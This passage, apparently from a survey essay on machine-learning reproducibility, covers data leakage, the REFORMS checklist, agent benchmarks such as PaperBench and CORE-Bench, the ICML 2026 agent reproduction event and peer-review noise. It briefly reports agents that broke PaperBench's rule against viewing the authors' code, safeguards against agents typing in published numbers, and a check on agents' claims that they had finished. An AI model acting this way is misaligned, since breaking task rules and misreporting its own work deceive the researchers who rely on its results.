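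"Are GANs Created Equal?" found no evidence that any version of the GAN consistently beat one from the original 2014 paper. However, the Wasserstein GAN had a better average score than that version on all four datasets, by a wide margin on faces (41.3 against 55.0, where lower is better) and by only 0.1 on digits. Tuning therefore explains much of the claimed progress on GANs, though perhaps not all.

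In reinforcement learning, the choice of program can matter as much as its settings. Henderson and colleagues ran three published programs for the same algorithm on the same task, with the same network size, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who used the third program as a baseline would have beaten it easily. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites a comparison of that algorithm with a popular successor by Engstrom and others, who concluded that most of the difference came from small improvements in the successor's code, not from the new method itself. Public code helps in such cases because readers can find these improvements.

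Transformers and diffusion models have since largely replaced LSTMs and GANs, so these rankings are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still make the same underlying mistake, as the case of min-p sampling showed in 2025.

### Data leakage

A badly tuned baseline makes a new method look good by comparison, whereas leakage inflates the score itself. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, studied it in fields such as medicine and political science, where researchers use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Their definition is broad. It covers any misleading link between the inputs and the answers that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They list eight types:

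| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on the same patients it learned from |
| Preparing training and test data together | They make extra copies of rare cases and then divide the data, so copies end up on both sides |
| Choosing inputs with the test data | They keep the measurements that best predict the test answers |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
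| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it |
| Leakage over time | A model that should forecast the future learns from data later than the test cases |
| Related samples | Different images of one patient are in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

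Kapoor and Narayanan compiled 22 earlier papers that had found such errors, affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, puts the total at 648 papers in 30 fields. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes leakage in a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that had been cited more than 600 times before anyone found the error.

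The total more than doubled because the list now draws on 41 papers about errors instead of 22, so the increase doesn't show that leakage became more common. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. They deliberately left out research on machine-learning methods, so the count is weak evidence about papers at NeurIPS or ICML. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, obscure this exclusion by describing the work as a survey of the machine-learning literature.

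### Civil wars that a model seemed to predict

Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can change a conclusion. Several political scientists had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had errors, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models performed better. All four were published in leading journals.

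One paper filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which put information about the test cases into the training set. Two other papers wrongly reused a filled-in dataset, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the complex model's lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace.

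Kapoor and Narayanan say that these papers "fail to reproduce", because they call a finding reproducible only if the data analysis is also correct. Under Pineau and colleagues' definition, the papers could still be reproducible, since anyone could run the public code on the public data and get the same inflated scores. But the public code also exposed the errors, which nobody could have found from the papers alone.

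Nine of the 12 papers also gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons, so they had not ruled out chance. One of the nine reported an AUC of 0.85 for its model on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the baselines.

Papers on machine-learning methods have some protection against leakage, because most use benchmarks with a fixed test set that somebody else prepared. That rules out several of the eight types, but not duplicates between the training and test data. The web text used to train a language model may include the benchmark's questions, and outsiders can't check this if the developer keeps the text private.

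### What the REFORMS checklist can prevent

Kapoor and Narayanan joined 17 other researchers, including Odd Erik Gundersen, to write a checklist aimed at these faults. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, set out 32 items in eight groups, from the goals of the study to the limits of its conclusions. Five of the items bear directly on luck, weak baselines and leakage. Authors should:

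- justify that they compared their model with appropriate baselines;
- justify that they prepared the data and built the model using only the training set;
- explain how they dealt with duplicates and related samples, such as several scans of one patient;
- justify that each input is legitimate and doesn't give away the answer;
- give estimates of uncertainty and explain how they calculated them.

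Researchers must answer these items with an argument, which is harder to produce carelessly than a "yes". A medical researcher who has to explain how the study handled several scans from one patient may realise that it didn't. A written argument also gives reviewers something specific to challenge. Kapoor and colleagues intend the checklist for use from the planning stage, so researchers can still change the experiment when they find a problem.

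The checklist can't help much if authors don't recognise the mistake. A researcher who believes that filling in missing values before splitting the data is harmless will sincerely report that the test set stayed separate. Kapoor and Narayanan applied an earlier version, with 21 questions about leakage, to the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have detected every error, but they already knew what the errors were. They acknowledge that authors and reviewers need some expertise to use the checklist, that wrong answers could falsely reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

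The REFORMS group chose its items by reviewing earlier research and reaching a consensus, not by testing whether people who used the form made fewer mistakes. It lets authors and reviewers decide which items are relevant. Keita and Homan say that someone who made up their results could fill in REFORMS as easily as the NeurIPS form.

The group wrote the checklist for scientists who use machine learning and says a typical NeurIPS paper falls outside its scope, although parts of it could still be useful there. Expertise doesn't remove the risk in either setting. On the Princeton page, Narayanan admits to several such failures in his own applied work and says they will probably happen again.

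## Reproducing papers with AI agents

Finding leaked test data or an untuned baseline means opening the code and working through the experiment again. Few researchers have time to do that for another group's paper, but AI agents can do it with far less human time. In the summer of 2026, volunteers used agents to examine more than two thousand conference papers in 19 days.

### How an agent works through a paper

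Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, organised that event and called it ICML 2026 Open Reproductions. In a guide addressed to the agents themselves, ICML 2026 Agent Repro set out the procedure. An agent working on the Lisbon paper would go through five steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** It reads the paper and lists the main ones, for example that the new method scores 94% and beats the baseline by two points.
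2. **Get the code.** It downloads the authors' program and repairs whatever no longer runs. If the authors released nothing, it writes the program from the paper's description.
3. **Run the experiment.** It tries the program locally to catch errors cheaply, then rents a graphics card for the real run. If the real run is out of reach, it may use a tenth of the photographs, but it has to label the result "toy" and explain what stopped it.
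4. **Compare.** It sets its own score beside the published one and judges whether the gap is within the noise.
5. **Log.** It records each command, its output and how long it took in a public logbook, with one page per claim, and attaches the files so that others can rerun everything.

The choice between the authors' code and a new program carries the same risks for an agent as for a human team.

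Extracting a paper's claims takes more judgement than it seems to. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve runs by a coding agent on four papers. The agent matched all 158 targets it had drawn from them, but it divided the same paper into different targets between runs, so two runs that matched every target could cover different claims. The researchers also required evidence in the agent's files before accepting its report that it had finished.

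### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, is an early test of whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. It uses 20 papers that ICML 2024 selected for talks or spotlights. Agents got the paper, some clarifications from its authors and a machine with one graphics card, and had up to 12 hours to write a program that would regenerate the results. The researchers then ran that program on a clean machine, so that an agent couldn't get credit by typing in the published numbers. Agents could browse the web but not look at the authors' code, and the researchers gave 10 of the 646 runs a score of zero for breaking that rule.

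Grading took the most work. The team wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors, dividing the paper's contributions into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, each covering whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match. Each requirement is marked pass or fail, and the score for a group of requirements is their weighted average.

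Suppose the rubric for the Lisbon paper gives the new method a weight of 3 and a side experiment on insects a weight of 1. Within the new method, correct code has a weight of 1, running it has a weight of 1, and matching the 94% has a weight of 2. An agent that writes and runs the right code but gets 88% scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 50% for the method. If it never starts on the insects, its total is

(3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0)/4 = 37.5%

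A PaperBench score measures how much of the work an agent got right, so 21% doesn't mean the agent replicated a fifth of the papers. An agent can get a respectable score without confirming any of a paper's results.

In PaperBench's main test of how well AI agents replicate machine learning papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Most of the models stopped early, reporting that they had finished or were stuck. When PaperBench removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work piece by piece, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%. The programs that agents submitted ran for 5.5 minutes on average, so few of them can have trained anything large.

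That 21% isn't directly comparable with the 41% usually quoted for people with doctoral training, because the two figures cover different papers. Eight people who had, or were working towards, a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three people on each. The team let the best of the three continue. On three of those papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The people also had a slight advantage because they got the papers they felt most confident about and could use ChatGPT. Over a longer run, o1 led in the early hours but improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

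Another language model graded the replication attempts, because an expert needed tens of hours per paper. It had an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades on five papers, and grading cost about $66 per attempt. Running o1 cost about $400 in fees per attempt.

Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The original code for nearly all the papers is online, and newer models may have been trained on it, which would make a high score today hard to interpret.

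### Rerunning code and rebuilding it

CORE-Bench (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce a paper when given its code, which is easier than reproducing it without the code. It has three levels of difficulty. At the Easy level, the agent receives the code's output and answers questions about it. At the Medium level, it receives a ready-made software environment with instructions. At the Hard level, it must install the software and run the code itself before it can answer.

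Scores on the hard level rose quickly in 2025. Princeton's leaderboard page for *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding program, gives these results from automatic marking:

| Model running in Claude Code | Score on CORE-Bench Hard |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% |

On 3 December 2025, Kapoor announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that agents had effectively solved the benchmark. His team had first tested Opus 4.5 in the team's own scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and keeps it working. Nicholas Carlini then found that the same model did far better in Claude Code, especially after he fixed some marking errors. The news site Aigazine puts the score after human marking at 95%. If that figure is right, about 17 points of the result came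 from correcting the marking.

A benchmark of this kind needs a known right answer to every question, so it can only include papers whose code works. Code outside these benchmarks is less reliable. In RECLAIM, the 2026 test described earlier, an agent failed on most papers even when it could run existing code, and on far more when it had to write the code itself.

Simpler analyses are easier to rebuild. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. With the three best agents, the estimated effect had the same sign as the published one over 85% of the time and fell within the published 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode came first, but the same model did worse in two other scaffolds, so the scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

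Their study is useful for judging every other result in this area because they knew the published numbers were reproducible. When an agent failed to match them, either it had made a mistake or the paper had left something out. Even a very good agent sometimes gets the direction of a reproducible effect wrong, so one agent's failure to match a paper is rather weak evidence against the paper.

### Auditing without repeating the experiment

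Agents can also look for faults without running a paper's code. ReproRepo, a benchmark from June 2026, tests this using problems people have reported on GitHub with papers' code. Agents read each paper and its code, then listed what might stop someone from reproducing the work. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, named at least one obstacle similar to a reported one for about 90% of the papers, according to Oracore.

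The 90% figure requires only one match per paper, and missing data files and unlisted software versions are so common that an agent could guess them for almost any repository and often be right. The figure also excludes false alarms, which matter a good deal to an author who has to read the list. Still, a list of likely obstacles that takes little effort to produce is worth having before release, even if half of it is wrong.

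Iversen, Nasri and colleagues won the Best Paper Award in the 2026 reproducibility challenge for *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They drew 100 experimental papers at random from the main track. Their system, AuditOwl, compared each paper's claims with its code, then tried to refute every finding in a separate pass. It found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code, 388 of them of high or medium severity. When eleven researchers checked 120 findings from 30 papers, they judged only two to be wrong and about ten others to be trivial.

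Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the paper's description and what the program does. AuditOwl found the code behind every traced result for only eight papers. These discrepancies don't prove that the results are wrong, since a correct number can come from a script that the authors forgot to upload.

The 87% is also much higher than the roughly half of NeurIPS 2025 papers for which Hicsonmez and colleagues found training or test code. With a sample of 100, chance can't explain the gap. Some of the gap exists because the 87% figure leaves out theory papers and counts any code at all. The rest is consistent with the suspicion that Hicsonmez and colleagues' script missed a lot of code that year.

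In a similar but larger effort in economics, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published files behind 4,452 articles from five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%. This rate is less alarming than it sounds, because an article can have hundreds of numbers and one mismatch in an appendix was enough for it to be flagged.

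### Nineteen days at ICML

The ICML event ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Abid reported the results for Hugging Face in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. ICML accepted about 6,600 papers, according to Alpha-Search's *ICML 2026 Spotlight* (2026), so the logbooks covered about a third of them. The human challenge at NeurIPS accepted 16 papers in the same year.

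| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

The outcomes overlap, since a paper can have one verified claim and one falsified claim.

The event's total of 35,908 claims most likely counts a claim again each time another logbook covered it. The total works out to 5.3 claims for each of the 6,816 logbooks, and the logbooks of the two most active participants covered between five and six claims each. If all the claims were different, there would be 16 per examined paper. The total would also roughly fit the number of claims in all 6,600 accepted papers, including those nobody examined. The examined papers probably contained closer to 12,000 different claims.

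Participants competed for points under rules from Hugging Face (2026). Fully reproducing or fully refuting a claim earned two points, a toy-scale test earned one, and anything else earned nothing. Scoring reproductions and refutations equally was sensible because it gave nobody a reason to side with the authors. But an honest inconclusive result earned nothing, so participants had a reason to avoid hard claims and to push for a verdict on doubtful ones.

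The points also rewarded volume. The leader published 363 logbooks that counted and ProCreations, in second place, published 352, or about 19 a day each. The prizes were $4,000 in computing credits, and Hugging Face had people check the winners' work. ICML 2026 Agent Repro announced at the start that the first 750 participants to ask could also get $20 each in GPU time, which comes to at most $15,000, or about $2 per logbook. Participants could spend their own money too, but Abid lists small-scale tests, along with missing code and data, among the main reasons so many claims remained unsettled.

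### What the 51% counts

A paper counted toward the 51% if at least one of its claims passed, and most papers had about five. If each claim independently had only a 13% chance of passing, half the papers would still have at least one success (1 − 0.87⁵ = 50%). The 51% is therefore not the share of ICML papers that are reproducible, although human replication studies have produced figures in the same range. Requiring full reproduction lowers the figure to 12%, which is no better as a reproducibility rate because it counts papers whose experiments were too expensive to repeat as failures.

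Participants chose the 2,226 papers, as in the human challenge, so the papers weren't a random sample. The points gave participants an extra reason to pick claims that an agent could settle by calculation.

"Verified" also doesn't always mean that somebody repeated the experiment. If a paper used a commercial language model that wasn't itself the subject of the research, Hugging Face let agents substitute a similar open model and still counted the result as a full reproduction, though this is closer to replication. Success with a different model supports the general finding better than a rerun would, but a failure may only reflect the substitute.

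The 23% has the opposite problem. Each examined paper had about three logbooks of about five claims, or some 16 verdicts. Suppose every paper were sound and the agents and the judge together wrongly rejected 1.6% of claims. If the verdicts were independent and evenly spread, the share of papers with at least one falsified claim would be

1 − 0.984¹⁶ = 23%

Some of the falsifications were certainly real, but it takes very few errors to produce a number like that. Every additional logbook raises both that number and the 51%.

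### One judge, two verdicts

A language model, GLM-5.2, gave all the verdicts. Another user, replying to ProCreations, rebuilt the leaderboard from the public records and found 405 claims that the model had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. These claims came from 240 papers, close to Abid's 242. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified, 142 were marked verified in someone else's logbook with identical wording.

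The judge's conflicting verdicts on some claims may reflect differences in the evidence. One of these claims was a mathematical result for values of a parameter, α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths, and the result failed. Another participant found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a mismatch at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge assessed each logbook on the evidence in it, so it marked the first "falsified" and the second "verified". A mathematician with both logbooks would conclude that the claim is false at 2/3 and may well be true below it.

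Some falsifications were about a paper's wording more than its science. ProCreations, in *Falsification logbook*, labelled all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning in language models as falsified after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables and figures, without running a model. One claim was that accuracy fell by 39.7% as the tasks got harder. It fell by 39.7 percentage points, from about 66% to 26%, which is a drop of 60%. The paper's figure should be corrected, but the correction strengthens its finding that models struggle with harder tasks. A more serious problem was the paper's ranking of the models' scores for questions with fewer than 20 examples. On ProCreations's reading, the ranking reverses when the averages include only those questions.

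ProCreations's *Reproduction logbook* for a different paper used data and trained models that the paper's authors had released. It supported five claims and rejected a sixth, that a certain way of rewarding a model during training both reduces cheating and improves reasoning. On the hardest problems, cheating fell from 46% to 38% or 25%, depending on the version, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 tries also fell, from 42.8% to 3.1% or less.

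In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tried to reproduce a paper about what happens when developers train a model against a lie detector. The agent couldn't train anything, so it gave an existing model five maths problems. The model got two right, and its correct answers were longer than its wrong ones. The logbook lists this as toy-scale support for two of the paper's claims, but the result has no real connection to them. It lists the other three claims as inconclusive.

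The event's most valuable product was probably a short list of errors that survived human checking. Abid describes four kinds:

- a theorem about robustness had a flaw;
- some claims held in short experiments and failed in longer ones;
- the quantity that a program minimised in training wasn't the one in the paper's theory;
- padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, had distorted an evaluation.

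Rerunning the original code would not have exposed most of these problems. Finding them required checking a proof, running an experiment for longer than the authors had, or comparing the equations with the code.

Other falsifications proved wrong when people reviewed them. Abid concludes that agents still need human supervision to spot faulty assumptions, interpret how a system behaves over long runs and judge non-numerical results. Some authors have confirmed the agents' findings and begun correcting their papers.

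## Paper volume, review and closed models: the case that verification has weakened

People still had to check what the agents at ICML found, and conferences already had too few experienced reviewers for ordinary papers. Some researchers think this shortage and other recent changes have made published results less trustworthy, despite the checklists and code policies. They point to the number of papers, unreliable reviewing, uncorrected errors, and experiments on commercial models that outsiders can't inspect. The evidence is much stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

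### Ten times as many papers

The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Over the same decade, the share of empirical papers that linked to code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%, so a typical paper became easier to check. But the number lacking one or both grew from about 970 to about 4,100, which leaves someone trying to follow the whole field with about four times as many papers to take on trust.

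NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, up from 9,122 in 2021, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). ICML received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), an article on an earlier reviewing experiment at that conference. Checking by human volunteers hasn't kept pace. The reproducibility challenge on NeurIPS 2019 produced 84 reviewed reports, and the 2026 track accepted 16 papers, although a journal had to accept those first.

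Hicsonmez and colleagues add that individual papers have become harder to check. In their experience, reviewers dismiss simple methods as lacking novelty even when those methods beat the best existing results, so authors make their methods needlessly complicated. They give no figures, but researchers with simple methods do have an incentive to complicate them.

### Are reviewers overloaded?

The usual complaint is that each reviewer has more papers to read than before. Figures collected in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) don't support it for 2024 and 2025:

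| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 15,671 | 21,575 |
| Reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 13,640 | 20,518 |
| Submissions per reviewer | 0.81 | 0.63 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Area chairs | 624 | 823 | 1,393 | 1,663 |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

Both conferences recruited reviewers faster than submissions grew. ICLR's ratio of submissions to reviewers then rose again to about 0.90 in 2026, based on the 21,674 reviewers on the conference's fact sheet. These figures count listed reviewers and don't show how much work each person did. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews that year, or about 4.2 each. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that such totals don't establish that any particular reviewer's load increased.

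Experienced area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, have become scarcer relative to submissions. At ICLR, the number of area chairs rose by 32% while submissions rose by 60%. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS program chairs say they had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, many of them new to the job. The program chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion.

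Part of the problem is that many authors can't review. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, according to the conference's programme chairs. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the usual rate.

Reviewing also takes time that researchers could spend producing or checking results. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, count 125,048 reviews for ICLR 2027 by early November. They assume three hours per review, for a total of 188 working years. In their earlier paper they assumed two hours, which would give 125 years.

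Some reviewers use language models to save time. ICML 2026 banned this for one group of reviewers and allowed limited help for another. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that 22.5% of those under the ban admitted in an anonymous survey to using a model anyway. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. That is mildly reassuring about AI help, but it doesn't show whether reviewers read as carefully, because a reviewer can miss an error without the score changing.

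### What an acceptance tells a reader

Arbuzov and colleagues used ICLR's public ratings to test whether reviewing has become less reliable. They took the scores that reviewers gave before authors replied and calculated the review noise, which is the variance among reviews of the same paper divided by the variance between papers. Two reviews of one paper then have a correlation of

r = 1 / (1 + noise)

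The noise rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Over the same period the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458.

Averaging several reviews cancels some of the noise. The correlation between the average of n reviews and the average of n others is n / (n + noise), which is 0.59 for four reviews at the 2023 noise level and 0.42 for three at the 2027 level.

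To see what this does to decisions, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by average rating:

| Simulated with the settings of | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Chance of rejecting a paper in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2026 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 58.5% | 25% |

The growth in the number of papers explains less of this drop than it appears to. Most of the drop came in 2027, when ICLR cut its rating scale from six levels to four and the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute 4.7 points of that year's 5.4-point fall to these two changes and 0.7 to noisier reviews. The organisers may have had to accept fewer reviews per paper because of overload, but they chose the coarser scale.

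Reviewers don't seem to have become more careless either, at least up to 2025. Ratings of the same paper varied slightly less in 2025 than in 2023. But the ratings of different papers had also moved closer together. Clear accepts fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%, and six ratings in ten were just above or just below the threshold. Either the average submission had become more middling or reviewers had become more reluctant to praise, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

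The noise in final ratings shows no trend between 2018 and 2025, but this may not mean that review has held up, because reviewers may agree more after discussion simply by moving towards each other. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2021, their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion hardly brought the committees closer.

The model defines a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' opinions have in common, which is a bigger limitation for reproducibility. If every reviewer admires a paper whose test data leaked into its training set, that paper counts as good under the model. ICLR's chairs distinguish correctness from significance and say that correctness can take a huge amount of work to verify, but a single rating combines the two. Arbuzov and colleagues have good evidence that an ICLR acceptance has become a poorer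 guide to what other reviewers would think, but ratings can't show whether accepted results have become less reproducible.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Some errors can be found without running an experiment. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, searched for the references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, reported at least 100 hallucinated references. Some had invented titles and authors, and others added nonexistent co-authors to a real paper. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that 51 papers, or about 1%, were affected. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

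GPTZero benefits from alarm about AI text, and Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that ICLR had hired the company to check submissions. This commercial interest matters less than usual here because anyone can check the findings by looking up a title. The company's further estimate that about half the affected papers were largely AI-written deserves more suspicion because AI detectors sometimes flag human writing.

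The NeurIPS board replied that the content of these papers was "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might have asked a language model to format a half-remembered citation. The board is right that a false reference doesn't make an experiment wrong, but such a reference does show that at least one author put text into the paper without checking it, and that nobody caught it in review.

ICLR's chairs took a harder line with the 2026 submissions. They ran a program that searched for each reference in databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the titles of foreign papers, so at least three people examined every flagged submission. The chairs rejected all the confirmed cases and allowed appeals. Unlike a checklist, this process tested what authors had written. It worked because a program can look up whether a reference exists but can't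 check a reported score of 94% against a database.

Other organisations have adopted penalties. ACL, the main society for language processing research, issued a statement on rejecting such papers. In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review, began threatening authors with a one-year ban. According to CERN Courier (2026), the grounds include comments left behind by the language model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Such a comment is far more worrying for reproducibility than a false reference, because it suggests that the numbers in a table may be placeholders. Research integrity experts told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026) that arXiv may be unable to police the rule at scale.

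False references are also becoming more common in biomedical papers. Researchers found them in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to The Next Web. The NeurIPS rate was about one in 95, though a different tool produced that figure.

Authors and editors rarely retract papers for any kind of error. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that found a retraction rate of 0.05% in AI, or one paper in 2,000. At that rate, they would retract about six of the 12,026 papers from 2024. More than six probably have serious errors, since researchers have often found leakage and untuned baselines when they looked. The low rate more likely reflects conferences' limited power to correct the record. Retraction also doesn't always stop people from relying on a paper, since some papers in the study had up to eight times as many citations afterwards.

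### Limiting what authors may submit

On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped each person at two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the cap a stopgap while staff improve their tools for screening papers. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, and that a paper moderators reject still counts toward its author's limit.

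Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only 1.1%. Doubling every two years means growth of about 3% a month, so the cap may have had a small effect, though one month is too little to tell. The cap is also easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits the paper, not to the co-authors, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. A group of five people can still post ten papers a month.

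ICLR 2027 limited each author to 20 submissions. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before, and the chairs said even 20 was far more than anyone could reasonably contribute to. Authors who had never published at a major conference could submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the second rule blocked 3.6% of submissions and cut reviewing hours by about 4%. The newest authors led 76% of the blocked papers, although the simulation gave them the same range of ability as everyone else. Despite both limits, the number of submissions reviewed at ICLR 2027 more than doubled.

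### Results that depend on closed models

A closed model is one that people can use only through a company's service, without access to its trained weights. Suppose the Lisbon group compares its classifier with a commercial chatbot, which names 90% of the birds correctly. A year later the Toronto group runs the same script and gets 84%, because the company has updated the model without changing its name. If the company has withdrawn the model, the script only returns an error. Either can happen even if the Lisbon group released all its code and data and answered every checklist question truthfully.

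*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, found that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that an early version of the test had contained only prime numbers, and that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habitual answer to the other without properly testing any number. Their objection matters for deciding whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but either kind of change is an equal problem for someone trying to reproduce a paper that used the March version. The study covered only three months and two services, so it shows that the risk is real but not how many published results it has affected.

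Companies also withdraw models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, an early code-writing model (not the later coding agent of the same name). Kapoor and Narayanan counted about a hundred papers that had used it. OpenAI then agreed to keep it available to researchers, though it had no obligation to do so.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with public weights, because they can save the exact file and run it years later. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that much recent progress builds on such models, but the developers don't always publish the training code or data. They also found that the share of papers releasing their own trained weights fell in 2025, though less sharply than the share releasing code.

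Public weights don't help researchers check whether a training method works, because that requires training the model again. Only a few companies can afford to do that for the largest models. Other researchers can test the method on a small model, but if it fails there, its defenders can argue that it works only at a larger scale.

### The case that checking has become easier

The Stanford statistician David Donoho considers machine learning results unusually easy to check. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) he credits the field's rapid progress to shared data, shared code and shared tasks with a public score, which together produce what he calls "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher can download a new method, run it on the same test set and try to improve on it within a day, a step that takes months in most laboratory sciences.

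This is largely true of the part of the field that works openly. Volunteers could not have examined more than two thousand ICML papers in 19 days if the code and data had been private. People also check code informally when they build on it. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it, although better papers may be more likely to come with code.

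Donoho's argument is weaker outside that open part, because code release has stopped growing and nobody can download a closed model. A shared task also tests only whether a method gets a given score, so researchers who all use the same flawed test set will agree on wrong results.

AI can find errors before publication as well as produce them. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, report on a Google tool that criticises drafts privately. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experiments said it had led them to run new ones. These shares may be too high, because the respondents chose to use the tool and Google staff co-wrote the report, but even shares half as large would mean that authors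 caught many errors before review.

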